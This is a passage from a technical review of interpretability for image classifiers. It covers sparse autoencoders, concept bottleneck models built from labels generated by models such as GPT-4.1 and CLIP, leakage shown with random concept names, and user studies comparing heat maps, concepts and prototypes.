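On photographs of fish, the latents recovered seven of ten labelled body parts. Parts that covered more patches were easier to recover, which is a problem for discovering rare features. Klotz and colleagues had a similar failure with purple underparts, which very few CUB birds have.

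Beattie and colleagues also tried a task closer to discovery. *Heliconius* butterflies of different species can look almost identical, and biologists have learned to separate them by small differences in their wings. The researchers took each latent's highest activation in each photograph and ranked the latents by how well they separated two lookalike subspecies:

$$\text{selectivity} = 2\left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - \frac{1}{2}\right|$$

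Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of photographs of the two subspecies. Among all pairs with one photograph of each subspecies, $U/(n_1 n_2)$ is the share in which the photograph of one particular subspecies has the higher activation. If that share is 95%, selectivity is 0.9.

The top-ranked latent matched a known distinguishing trait, such as the fringe of the hindwing, in all three pairs of subspecies tested. For each pair, three to five of the top five latents matched such a trait. The expert who judged the matches was one of the paper's authors, so an independent check would be worthwhile. The method needed only subspecies labels, but the evaluation again relied on traits that biologists already knew. Latents that matched no known trait could be useless or could mark traits that nobody has described.

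### Competing with supervised detectors

On CUB, every autoencoder that Klotz and colleagues tested matched the attributes much less well than linear probes trained on the attribute labels, so the embeddings contained information that the latents did not isolate. The probes also had an advantage, because they could learn systematic errors in the labels.

Goldberg and colleagues found a smaller gap between labelled and extracted concepts, using embeddings from a Llama model that handles both images and text. They trained a supervised linear classifier for each concept. To extract concepts, they grouped the embeddings of image patches or pieces of text into 1,000 clusters, then used validation labels to pick the best cluster for each concept.

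They then had to decide whether a whole image or text contained the concept. One rule used the strongest patch or piece of text, and another used the average. They also asked the model directly. The table gives F1 scores, with the text datasets in the last three rows.

| Dataset | Supervised, strongest | Cluster, strongest | Supervised, average | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (objects) | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
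| OpenSurfaces (materials) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Pascal (objects and parts) | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| PERSUADE (arguments in essays) | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| El Capitan (topics in software reviews) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| GoEmotions (emotions in comments) | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

Under the same rule, the supervised classifiers scored higher than the clusters on all six datasets, but often by only a few points. The clusters with the "strongest" rule always scored higher than the supervised classifiers with the "average" rule, so the choice of rule mattered more here than whether the concept's direction came from labels. Differences in how scores were read may partly explain the larger gap on CUB, where Klotz and colleagues used one embedding per photograph and a fixed threshold of zero. Goldberg and colleagues used labels to help choose the threshold and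 layer for each concept. CUB's attributes are also more fine-grained than most of the concepts in the table.

*AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, made a similar comparison between sparse autoencoders and other methods on Google's Gemma 2 language models. It tested two tasks, detecting a concept in text and steering the model's output towards it. For detection, one of the best methods was a simple supervised direction, computed by subtracting the average embedding of texts without the concept from the average of texts with it. For steering, writing an instruction in the prompt worked best. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task.

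In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared classifiers trained on autoencoder latents with classifiers trained on the original embeddings, on more than 100 datasets with yes-or-no labels. They included conditions more favourable to the autoencoders, where a dictionary of ready-made concepts ought to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. Classifiers trained on latents did better on some datasets, but adding latents to the set of available methods brought no consistent improvement.

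If labels for a concept already exist, a supervised detector is therefore the safer choice. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng et al., 2025) recommends this division of labour, and Beattie and colleagues make a similar case for using autoencoders in science. The division is reasonable, but discovering unknown concepts is the task that existing labels are least able to evaluate.

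### What a poor match means

If no latent matches "striped wing", the extraction may have missed a concept that the network uses. If a latent matches nothing on the list, the list may lack the concept that the latent represents. The labels can also be wrong. Suppose 100 photographs show an attribute, and the annotators miss 20 of them and mistakenly mark 20 that don't show it. A latent that detected the attribute perfectly would have 80% precision and 80% recall, and so an F1 of 0.80.

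Klotz and colleagues show examples of several of these cases. For "orange upperparts", three of the four photographs with the strongest activation had negative labels because the orange was on the bird's underside. The latents had apparently learned "orange" without the location. For "striped breast", the birds did have stripes, but one label was wrong. For "sports ball" in COCO, all four photographs showed tennis, including one without a visible ball, so the latent probably represented the setting and not the object. Beattie and colleagues also found that a highly ranked latent's top image labelled as one butterfly subspecies actually showed the other.

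An average matching score cannot distinguish these cases. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of their unmatched latents represent backgrounds or simple visual features that still matter to the model. They did not test this, and could not have done so with synCUB alone, because the response score measures changes in the latents, not in a classifier's prediction.

An experiment could separate the two readings. Researchers would choose an attribute that no latent in a bird classifier's dictionary matches well, such as "striped wing", and make pairs of photographs that differ only in that attribute. They would measure how the species score changes within each pair, use half of the pairs to search the whole dictionary for latents that respond, and use the other half to confirm the response. If the species score changed but no latent responded reliably, the extraction would have missed something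 the classifier uses. If a latent responded reliably despite its poor match, the original labels would be the more likely problem. If neither changed, the classifier probably doesn't rely on striped wings, and a missing latent would matter little to the explanation.

To test a latent that matches nothing on the attribute list, researchers would subtract its contribution from the embedding and see whether the species score changed. If it did, people who had not seen the list would describe the photographs in which the latent was most active, and a second group would use that description to label new photographs. If their labels matched the latent's activations, and editing the described property changed its activation, the list had left out a real concept. If people could not agree on a description, the classifier would be using something that does not qualify as a concept.

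The cartoon robots of Skirzyński and colleagues would be a good first test because their concepts are known. Researchers could deliberately leave foot shape off the label list and check whether the experiment correctly identified the list as the problem.

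## Concept names and labels generated by AI models

Researchers increasingly use AI models to label photographs for concepts and to name latents. In one approach, a language model lists concepts before training, and a second model scores the photographs for those concepts. In the other, researchers extract concepts from a trained network, and an AI model then names them.

### From class names to a concept bottleneck

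In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) start with a trained network, photographs and a list of class names. They ask GPT-3, a language model, for the most important features for recognising each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. For the birds in CUB, they ask only for the features.

A program then shortens the list by deleting concepts longer than 30 characters, concepts too similar to a class name, near-duplicates, and concepts that match hardly any of the training photographs. Without the class-name filter, a concept such as "jay" could give away the answer.

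CLIP replaces the human labellers. One part of CLIP, $E_I$, embeds images and another, $E_T$, embeds texts. The score of photograph $x_i$ for concept $t_j$ is

$$P_{ij} = E_I(x_i) \cdot E_T(t_j).$$

The trained network must now learn to produce similar scores from its own embeddings. For each concept, let $p$ be the list of CLIP's scores for all training photographs and $q$ the network's scores, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training adjusts a matrix of weights to maximise

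$$\text{sim}(p, q) = \frac{p^3 \cdot q^3}{\|p^3\|\,\|q^3\|},$$

where the cube applies to each number in the list. A score of 2 becomes 8 while a score of 1 stays 1, so the photographs that match a concept best have the most influence. The program drops any concept whose similarity stays below 0.45 on validation photographs. Finally, a linear layer learns to predict the classes, with about 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

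The final bird model had 211 concepts and classified 74.3% of the photographs correctly, compared with 76.7% for the original network. On ImageNet, the figures were 72.0% and 76.1%. "Label-free" refers only to concept labels. The bird network had already been trained on labels for the 200 species, so its embeddings separated the species before GPT-3 generated any concepts.

The vocabulary is not fixed either. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) generated five separate lists of concepts for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The language model proposed an average of 26.4 concepts per class, and similar filters removed about a third of them. Some concepts that no photograph can show still get through. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found "warm to the touch" in lists generated for skin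 lesions.

### Text embeddings as concept detectors

LaBo, short for "Language in a Bottle", uses CLIP's scores directly as concept scores and learns only the final weights. Post-hoc bottlenecks can do the same if the network they explain is CLIP's image encoder. The embedding of a phrase such as "blue crown" then replaces the concept activation vector, so nobody has to collect pictures of blue crowns. LaBo gets its phrases from a language model, while the original post-hoc method took them from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge.

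This is limited by how well the text embeddings distinguish the phrases. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that "white undertail covert" and "white undertail feather" may have very similar embeddings, even though the difference could help identify a bird.

VLG-CBM, a third method of this kind, uses the object detector Grounding DINO instead of CLIP. The detector draws a box around whatever matches a phrase, which gives a yes-or-no label and a location.

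### Extracting first and naming afterwards

*Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings and uses the latents as the bottleneck. Each latent gets the name whose text embedding is closest to the latent's direction, even if no available word fits it. In an example from De Santis and colleagues, the method's top concepts for a photograph of a Great Grey Shrike were "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea", and it predicted the wrong species.

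De Santis and colleagues also extract concepts with a sparse autoencoder, but their method, M-CBM, works with networks other than CLIP. After training the autoencoder, they remove latents that are rarely active and contribute almost nothing to the network's performance.

GPT-4.1, a model that accepts text and images, then names each remaining latent. It is given ten photographs that strongly activate the latent, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. Five of the non-activating photographs are random and five closely resemble the activating ones, which should encourage a specific name. The researchers instruct GPT-4.1 not to use class names, and they merge latents whose names mean almost the same thing.

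They treat each name as a hypothesis about the latent, so they have GPT-4.1 label whether photographs show the named property rather than use the latents themselves as concept scores. GPT-4.1 labels up to about 1,000 photographs per concept, about half of which activate the latent. It sees them in grids of 25, next to a reference grid of the 25 photographs that activate the latent most.

For each concept, a new concept layer learns to predict these labels from the original network's embeddings, using only the photographs that GPT-4.1 labelled for that concept. A sparse linear classifier then predicts the class from the concept scores.

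If a latent responds to blue heads but GPT-4.1 names it "blue crown", the final concept score will follow GPT-4.1's labels for "blue crown" rather than the latent's activations. The name then describes the score better, but this weakens the claim that the concept comes from the original network.

### What the labels cost

De Santis and colleagues paid about \$0.14 per concept for labelling and \$0.02 for naming. At \$0.16 per concept, the total is about \$44 for the 278 concepts on CUB and \$424 for the 2,648 on ImageNet. At about two minutes per concept, labelling would take roughly 9 hours for CUB and nearly four days for ImageNet if the program handled one concept at a time.

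These prices depend on labelling only a small sample. At the same price per label, labelling all 1.3 million ImageNet training photographs for all 2,648 concepts would cost about \$480,000. The researchers estimate that showing GPT-4.1 one photograph at a time instead of 25 would raise the ImageNet labelling bill from \$370 to \$9,250.

### How well the labels match human ones

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared labels from three AI models with human labels on CUB and CelebA, and with the known properties of objects in Shapes3D, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. LLaVA is a model that answers questions about images. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

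| Labeller | CUB | CelebA | Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.64 |
| LLaVA | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.13 / 0.13 |

The models did worst on Shapes3D, although its concepts are basic colours and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that its artificial scenes differ too much from the models' training images. How easy a concept seems to a person is evidently a poor guide to whether a model can label it.

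Grounding DINO may have done so well on CUB partly because information about the species helped it. The original VLG-CBM searches for each concept only in photographs of the classes assigned to that concept, and the comparison may have kept this design. Such help would also explain why the detector did so much worse on faces.

De Santis and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 293 CUB attributes, with 25 photographs for each. Its labels matched the human labels 65.9% of the time when it was given only the concept's name, 69.5% with a grid of reference pictures, and 74.0% with the grid and one photograph at a time. The reference pictures clearly helped, but the absolute figures are hard to interpret because the human labels contain many errors.

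In a related test, GPT-4.1 wrongly marked about 20% of ordinary negative photographs as showing the concept. At that rate, false positives would outnumber true positives for rare concepts, as they would with randomly flipped labels. M-CBM reduces this problem by choosing many photographs that activate the latent, which are more likely to show the concept.

In that test, the researchers also replaced 5 of the 25 reference pictures with pictures of another concept to see whether this would confuse GPT-4.1. The false-positive rate was 23.2% on photographs of that other concept and 19.8% on ordinary negatives. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was only one such photograph per concept, so the test could easily have missed a small effect.

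Park and colleagues gave ChatGPT the list of CUB concepts and had it label each species instead of each photograph. They report 21.8% agreement with the human labels. This figure may count only concepts that ChatGPT or the human labels marked as present, because if it counted all matching yes-or-no answers, ChatGPT would have done far worse than a coin toss. For example, two lists of 20 present concepts with 7 in common agree on 7 of 33 concepts, or 21%.

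A bottleneck model trained on ChatGPT's labels still classified 68.5% of the birds correctly, compared with 74.3% for one trained on human labels. Randomly flipping a fifth of the human labels lowered accuracy much further, to 50.4%. This is probably because ChatGPT's errors are the same for every photograph of a species, so even an incorrect list of labels can identify the species.

GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and the other labellers are no newer, so these results may underestimate what current models can do. Some researchers also use AI models as judges. *CBX-Bench* (2026) uses a council of models to evaluate the explanations of concept bottleneck models. Such judges need to be checked against people, as the labellers do.

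### Accurate classes from inaccurate concepts

Debole and colleagues also trained bottleneck models on the AI labels. They gave every model the dataset's own concept list, so that only the source of the labels and the design of the model varied. This ruled out *Discover-then-Name*, which cannot use a list chosen in advance. The tasks were to recognise a red pill-shaped object in Shapes3D, a celebrity's gender in CelebA and the bird species in CUB. Each cell gives the F1 score for the class, then the AUC for the concepts.

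| Model | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, human or known labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| Standard, LLaVA labels | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Label-Free | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

A model could classify accurately without good concepts. On CUB, the Label-Free model nearly matched the standard model at classifying species, although its concept scores were far worse. VLG-CBM had much better concept scores but classified species less accurately.

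An AUC of 0.5 normally means that scores are no better than guessing, so values such as 0.25 would mean that the scores usually rank photographs in the wrong order. That seems unlikely for so many models, so the figures may be on a different scale and are more useful for comparing models than as absolute measures.

Debole and colleagues attribute LaBo's poor result on birds to the lack of a network already trained on CUB, which every other model tested had. Species accuracy may therefore depend more on the underlying network than on the concepts.

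### Replacing the names with random words

If a model depends on its concepts, replacing them with nonsense should make it much less accurate. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that linear models could still exceed 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes when their concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

The cause is partly simple algebra. In a Label-Free model, one matrix $W_c$ turns the embedding $h$ into concept scores, and another, $W_F$, turns those into class scores:

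$$y = W_F(W_c h) = (W_F W_c)\,h$$

The two steps amount to a single weighted sum of the embedding. Suppose the best Blue Jay score is $2h_1 - h_2$. If "crest" is $h_1 + h_2$ and "blue crown" is $h_1 - h_2$, the model can compute it as

$$0.5\,(\text{crest}) + 1.5\,(\text{blue crown}).$$

If the concepts are instead "pizza", equal to $h_1 + 2h_2$, and "lawsuit", equal to $h_2$, then

$$2\,(\text{pizza}) - 5\,(\text{lawsuit})$$

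gives exactly the same score for every photograph. This always works if there are at least as many independent concepts as numbers in the embedding. Earlier studies cited by De Santis and colleagues found that about half as many can be enough in practice. Their own bird model has 278 concepts for an embedding of 512 numbers.

Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step to the calculation of the concept scores, so the two matrices no longer merge into one. They also propose checking a concept list before training. They convert each photograph's concept scores into shares $c_j$ that add up to 1, and calculate the entropy:

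$$H = -\sum_j c_j \log c_j$$

The entropy is 1.39 when four concepts are equally strong, and 0.17 when one has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each. A low value means that only a few concepts have large shares for each photograph. The researchers treat this as a sign that the list of concepts is relevant, but it doesn't prove that these concepts are visible in the photograph.

Automatic image labelling can also let a model classify accurately with random concept names. VLG-CBM assigns concepts to classes and then labels each concept only on images of its assigned classes. De Santis and colleagues replaced its bird concepts with phrases such as "bird pizza" but kept the class assignments. The model came close to the original network's accuracy on CUB while using only one or two concepts per prediction.

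Suppose the program assigns the concept "bird pizza" to Blue Jays. The detector marks a bird pizza as present in some Blue Jay photographs, and every photograph of another species counts as a negative example. A network trained on these labels learns to detect Blue Jays, whatever the concept is called. CUB's majority vote adds species information to the labels in a similar way.

When De Santis and colleagues labelled every concept on photographs of all species, accuracy fell substantially for both real and random names. Real names gave slightly higher accuracy when the model could use only a few concepts per decision. Random words still gave much higher accuracy than guessing, so the labelling procedure was not the only source of leakage.

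### Limiting the number of concepts per decision

A model that combines hundreds of weakly relevant scores has more ways to recover class information than one that uses five, so comparing their accuracy is unfair. One remedy is to compare models with the same number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of non-zero weights per class.

NEC can be too restrictive when there are few classes. With three classes and five weights each, the whole model can use at most 15 concepts, even if objects in the same class look very different. De Santis and colleagues therefore count concepts separately for each decision. If concept $k$ has score $s_k$ and weight $w_k$ for a class, its contribution is $u_k = |s_k w_k|$. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions make up at least 95% of the total, averaged over photographs and classes.

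M-CBM's five largest concept contributions for the Great Grey Shrike were 4.64 for "black mask across eyes", 1.75 for a grey body with white underparts, 1.60 for white wingbars, and 0.30 and 0.23 for two others. The total is 8.52 if the remaining concepts contributed nothing. The first three add up to 7.99, just short of the required 8.09, so this decision needs four concepts.

The table compares accuracy at an NCC of 5 with average accuracy over six NCC limits from 5 to 30. "VLG-CBM, all images" labels each concept on photographs of every class, and the *Discover-then-Name* figures are for the better of two CLIP networks.

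| Model | CUB, NCC 5 | CUB, average | ImageNet, NCC 5 | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-Free | 58.1% | 71.1% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| *Discover-then-Name* | 48.1% | 66.2% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| VLG-CBM, all images | 69.1% | 72.3% | – | – |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 74.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% |

Label-Free bottlenecks had a reported accuracy of 74.3% on CUB with 25 to 35 weights per class, but only 58.1% when limited to about five concepts per decision. M-CBM lost very little accuracy under this limit. Its advantage over *Discover-then-Name* may be partly due to the underlying networks, since M-CBM used one trained on bird species and *Discover-then-Name* has to use CLIP.

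A short list of concepts does not prove that their names are right. VLG-CBM with random names needed fewer than two concepts per decision, because each concept's score already identified a species. Even for M-CBM, real concepts had no clear advantage over random words on CUB once the model could use ten or more per decision. A fair comparison therefore also needs a version with random names and the same limit on concepts per decision.

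De Santis and colleagues also repeated the M-CBM pipeline with InternVL3.5, an openly available model, in place of GPT-4.1. Its concept names were more generic, so more concepts merged, leaving 195 for CUB and 1,768 for ImageNet. At an NCC of 5, accuracy fell by 15.4 points on ImageNet but only 2.3 on CUB. However, the AUC for predicting each labeller's own answers fell from 0.90 to 0.74 on CUB and from 0.89 to 0.71 on ImageNet. The researchers suggest that leakage may explain the small accuracy loss on CUB, because separating its 200 species probably takes less information than separating ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes. If so, species accuracy on CUB is a particularly weak test of an AI labeller.

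## Direct comparisons of heat maps, concepts and prototypes

Researchers usually compare a new explanation method with others of its own kind, such as one heat map method with another. Few experiments test different kinds of explanation in the same way. Some of these check the explanations automatically against a known right answer. Others ask people to use or judge the explanations, and the results depend heavily on the task.

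### Artificial birds with removable parts

Nobody knows in advance how much the beak in a photograph of a real Blue Jay should matter to a classifier. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) addresses this problem with computer-generated birds of 50 classes, built from parts such as a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. A researcher can remove one part, run the classifier again and record how the class score changes. That change is the part's true importance, which a good explanation should match. Removing a whole part also avoids the unnatural holes that ordinary deletion tests leave in an image.

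The benchmark includes scores for completeness, correctness and contrastivity. Completeness here means that the explanation covers all the parts that matter, and correctness means that it covers only those parts. If only the beak and tail matter, an explanation that marks the beak, tail and wings is complete but not fully correct. Contrastivity is high if the explanation distinguishes between classes.

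Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, used 500 of these images to compare their own concept method with five heat-map methods. ConEx normally starts from a list of visible properties written by a language model. A second model outlines each property in photographs, and ConEx subtracts the average embedding of other outlined pieces from the average for that property to get a concept vector. It then draws one map per concept and adds up the maps. The weight of concept $k$ is the share of the class probability $p$ that disappears when the computer blacks out the concept's region:

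$$w_k = \frac{p - p_{\setminus k}}{p}$$

If blacking out the crest lowers the Blue Jay probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the crest gets a weight of 0.75.

| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Score-CAM | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Iterated Integrated Attributions | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
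| ConEx | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

ConEx came first on all three scores, but only 0.02 to 0.04 ahead of the best heat map. It had an advantage because, for this test, Elisha and colleagues gave it the benchmark's own list of parts as its concepts, while the heat maps used only the pixels. It also benefited from weighting each concept by blanking out its region, which is close to how the benchmark measures the right answer. The comparison included no prototype network or other concept method.

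The researchers also tested heat maps with and without the concept step on ImageNet photographs. Adding the step to Grad-CAM improved the area under the insertion curve from 54.9 to 58.7 (higher is better) and the area under the deletion curve from 12.7 to 8.9 (lower is better). For Iterated Integrated Attributions, which was already the better method, the gains were under one point. Because the concept weights come from a deletion experiment, success on a deletion test is partly to be expected.

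### Preference, performance and trust

A person who calls an explanation clear is expressing a preference. Measuring performance requires a task with a right answer, such as predicting how the classifier will label the next photograph.

A reader who understands an explanation may still fail to notice that the classifier is wrong, so a study has to test understanding and error detection separately. Suppose a classifier mistakes an Indigo Bunting for a Blue Jay and explains its answer with "blue crown: present". A reader can understand the explanation, see that the crown is blue and accept the wrong species. A heat map that highlights the head, or a prototype of a Blue Jay's blue head, could be just as reassuring.

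*HIVE* (Sunnie Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations help people tell a classifier's right predictions from its wrong ones. *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) cites it among several studies as evidence that explanations may lead people to misplace their trust in AI systems.

Earlier studies differ on which kind of explanation people prefer, perhaps because they offered different choices. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues in which people preferred example images to heat maps. They also cite *"Help Me Help the AI"* (2023), in which Sunnie Kim, Watkins and colleagues found that users of a bird-identification app preferred concepts to both heat maps and examples, because concepts resembled the way people reason and explain things.

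Panigrahi and colleagues also report that the birders disliked numerical scores beside the concepts and found long lists overwhelming. With heat maps and prototypes, the birders struggled to tell which object a highlighted region referred to and wanted to know why the region mattered.

### Up to 32 concepts against ten example photographs

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether the popular kind of explanation also helps people perform better. They recruited 125 people through Mechanical Turk and split them into four groups. Three groups received explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and the fourth saw ten example images that the model had assigned to a given class.

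Each participant viewed ten photographs of scenes. In the concept groups, they marked every concept on the list as present or absent. The interface used their answers to calculate a score for each of four classes, and they then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. The explanations were weighted sums of concepts fitted to the model's output, so the study tested a form of explanation rather than the researchers' own method. For the concept groups, the last column of the table uses the class with the highest calculated score.

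| Explanation | Visible concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Model's class identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| 10 example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Concepts were at most 4.8 points better than examples and took longer to use. The standard deviations between people were 22 to 30 points, so if the groups were about equal in size, chance could easily produce a gap of 4.8 points. Random guessing among four classes would be right 25% of the time, but the study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either kind helped.

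The researchers used only photographs for which the calculation gives the model's class when every concept is marked correctly. People who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%, so the whole loss of about 35 points came from mistakes in recognising the concepts. People would presumably do worse on photographs where the explanation itself disagrees with the model.

People also spent less time on each concept when the list was longer, about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32. Even at the faster rate, checking all 112 concepts of a typical CUB bottleneck model would take more than two and a half minutes per bird.

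In the second part of the study, participants saw how often explanations of different lengths matched the model and chose the length they preferred. Eight concepts were the choice of 28% of participants, while 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64. The remaining 12% chose four, the shortest option.

From these results, Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. They base this limit mainly on participants' preferences, since the share of classes identified hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts. Recognition dropped most between 8 and 16 concepts, which supports even shorter lists. But the participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers note that a developer looking for a fault may accept a longer list if it matches the model more closely.

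### Learning to predict the classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, proposed a different test of understanding. People first study photographs together with explanations and the model's answers, then predict the model's answers for new photographs without explanations. An explanation is useful if it teaches them a rule that applies to new images.

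Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, used this procedure to compare their concept method with ACE and CRAFT. VisionLogic selects the few numbers in the final embedding that are enough to reproduce a prediction. It ranks the numbers by their contribution to the predicted class, then adds their contributions to the scores of all classes, one number at a time, until the predicted class has the highest total. Suppose the predicted class is Blue Jay. The first number adds 3 to Blue Jay and 3.5 to Indigo Bunting, and the second adds 1 to Blue Jay and −1 to Indigo Bunting. The totals are then 4 and 2.5, so two numbers are enough.

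For each chosen number, the method blurs boxes in the photograph until the number falls below the range in which it usually supports that class. Participants saw these boxes without names for what was in them. Geng and colleagues also used boxes to present ACE and CRAFT, which kept the format the same across methods but may not have shown ACE and CRAFT at their best.

The study had 531 online participants, of whom 465 passed the attention and comprehension checks. Each person saw one pair of animals, with either one kind of explanation or none. There were three rounds, with 5, 10 and 15 training images, each followed by seven test images. The husky and wolf pair tested whether people could detect a bias in the model, the otter and beaver pair whether they could learn a strategy that wasn't obvious, and the kit fox and red fox pair whether they could understand the model's failures. The table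 shows the average share of correct predictions over the three rounds.

| Shown during training | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 68.2% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Control maps | 63.0% | 88.8% | 79.7% |
| ACE | 68.7% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| CRAFT | 60.5% | 89.4% | 78.5% |
| VisionLogic | 85.3% | 98.1% | 83.8% |

VisionLogic helped with huskies and wolves. The group using VisionLogic was ahead after five training images and reached 91% in the last round, compared with 70% for people without explanations. Its advantage over every other group was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

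The otter result is less certain. VisionLogic was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT, but not significantly better than no explanation ($p = 0.16$), and its group had only 18 people. For the foxes, the groups did not differ significantly overall, and people without explanations had the highest average. Geng and colleagues point out that the study of CRAFT had also found no benefit in this kind of task. Neither ACE nor CRAFT was significantly better than no explanation for any of the three pairs.

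High scores without explanations leave little room for improvement. They may also reflect knowledge of animals rather than of the model. If a person names the animal correctly with probability $q$, the model does so with probability $a$, and their errors are independent, then the person's answer matches the model's with probability

$$qa + (1-q)(1-a).$$

If a person and the model are each right 95% of the time, they agree in 90.5% of cases even if the person knows nothing about how the model works. The husky-or-wolf test is the most informative of the three because people predicted the model's answers poorly without help.

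It's also unclear what this study shows about heat maps. Geng and colleagues describe the control images as bottom-up saliency maps and cite the work that introduced gradient maps, but "bottom-up saliency map" usually means a map of what catches the human eye, which doesn't depend on the classifier. Even if the control images were gradient maps, the result wouldn't show how Grad-CAM would have done.

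The boxes that helped people were often imprecise. In a separate check on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they typically covered 46% of the image. They switched off the chosen number in 90% of cases, compared with 81% for randomly placed boxes of similar size tried in the same way. People may therefore have learned the biased rule from a fairly rough idea of where to look.

### Mock-ups of all three kinds

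Panigrahi and colleagues showed the same 24 people heat maps, concepts and prototypes. The participants had varying knowledge of birds and machine learning, and each saw 12 mock-up explanations for photographs from CUB. They had to name the most and least important parts of each bird according to the explanation, and later rated and ranked what they had seen.

The researchers wanted to compare ways of presenting explanations, so their results don't rank the three kinds. Each kind came in a static version and three interactive ones:

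- **Filtering:** a slider hid or revealed parts of the explanation according to their importance.
- **Overlays:** pointing at a heat map or prototype gave the name of the body part, and pointing at a concept showed where it was on the bird.
- **Counterfactuals:** participants could change up to six attributes, such as wing colour, and see how the explanation and prediction changed.

Participants preferred overlays to static explanations and counterfactuals, and found overlays the easiest way to connect pixels with named parts. An overlay adds a name to a heat map or prototype and shows where a concept is located. The preference suggests that people benefit from having both the name and the location, though the study measured this benefit by ratings. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the four presentations.

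The named concepts were not self-explanatory. The static concept version, which listed absent concepts with a line through them, confused 16 of the 24 participants. Six of those 16 worked out what it meant by editing the bird and watching the bars change.

The counterfactuals themselves also confused participants. Six attributes with two options each give $2^6 = 64$ possible birds, and half the participants found this version overwhelming. In 61 of 72 trials, people changed one attribute at a time and restored it before trying another. The researchers recommend building this restriction into the interface. Twenty participants still thought the edits helped them understand how the model reasons in general.

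No classifier produced these explanations, so the study could not test whether they were faithful or helped anyone notice a mistake. Panigrahi and colleagues also warn that people might keep editing an image until the explanation agrees with what they already believe. All participants had academic or research affiliations, and each had only about two minutes with an explanation.

### Ratings and matching tests by the methods' developers

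Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable the concepts in FaCT, the researchers' own network, were on a five-point scale. Volunteers saw the ten images that most activated each concept. The study used 200 randomly chosen concepts, half from an early layer and half from a late one, and, for comparison, 60 single channels of a similar network. Volunteers found the concepts much more interpretable than the channels.

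The study also tested whether adding a heat map to each image made a concept easier to interpret. Different groups of volunteers saw the same concept with and without the maps, which came from FaCT's own calculations. The maps raised ratings for early layers by about half a point on average. A concept for upward curves gained 2.5 points, presumably because people who see ten whole photographs can't easily tell that what they share is a curve somewhere in the image.

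The plotted comparison covers only concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without heat maps. Choosing low scores exaggerates the benefit, because some of those concepts were rated low by chance and would have scored higher with another group even without heat maps. The volunteers were divided into ten groups of about four, so the largest gains probably depend on very few ratings. A high rating also doesn't show that the volunteer found the right meaning.

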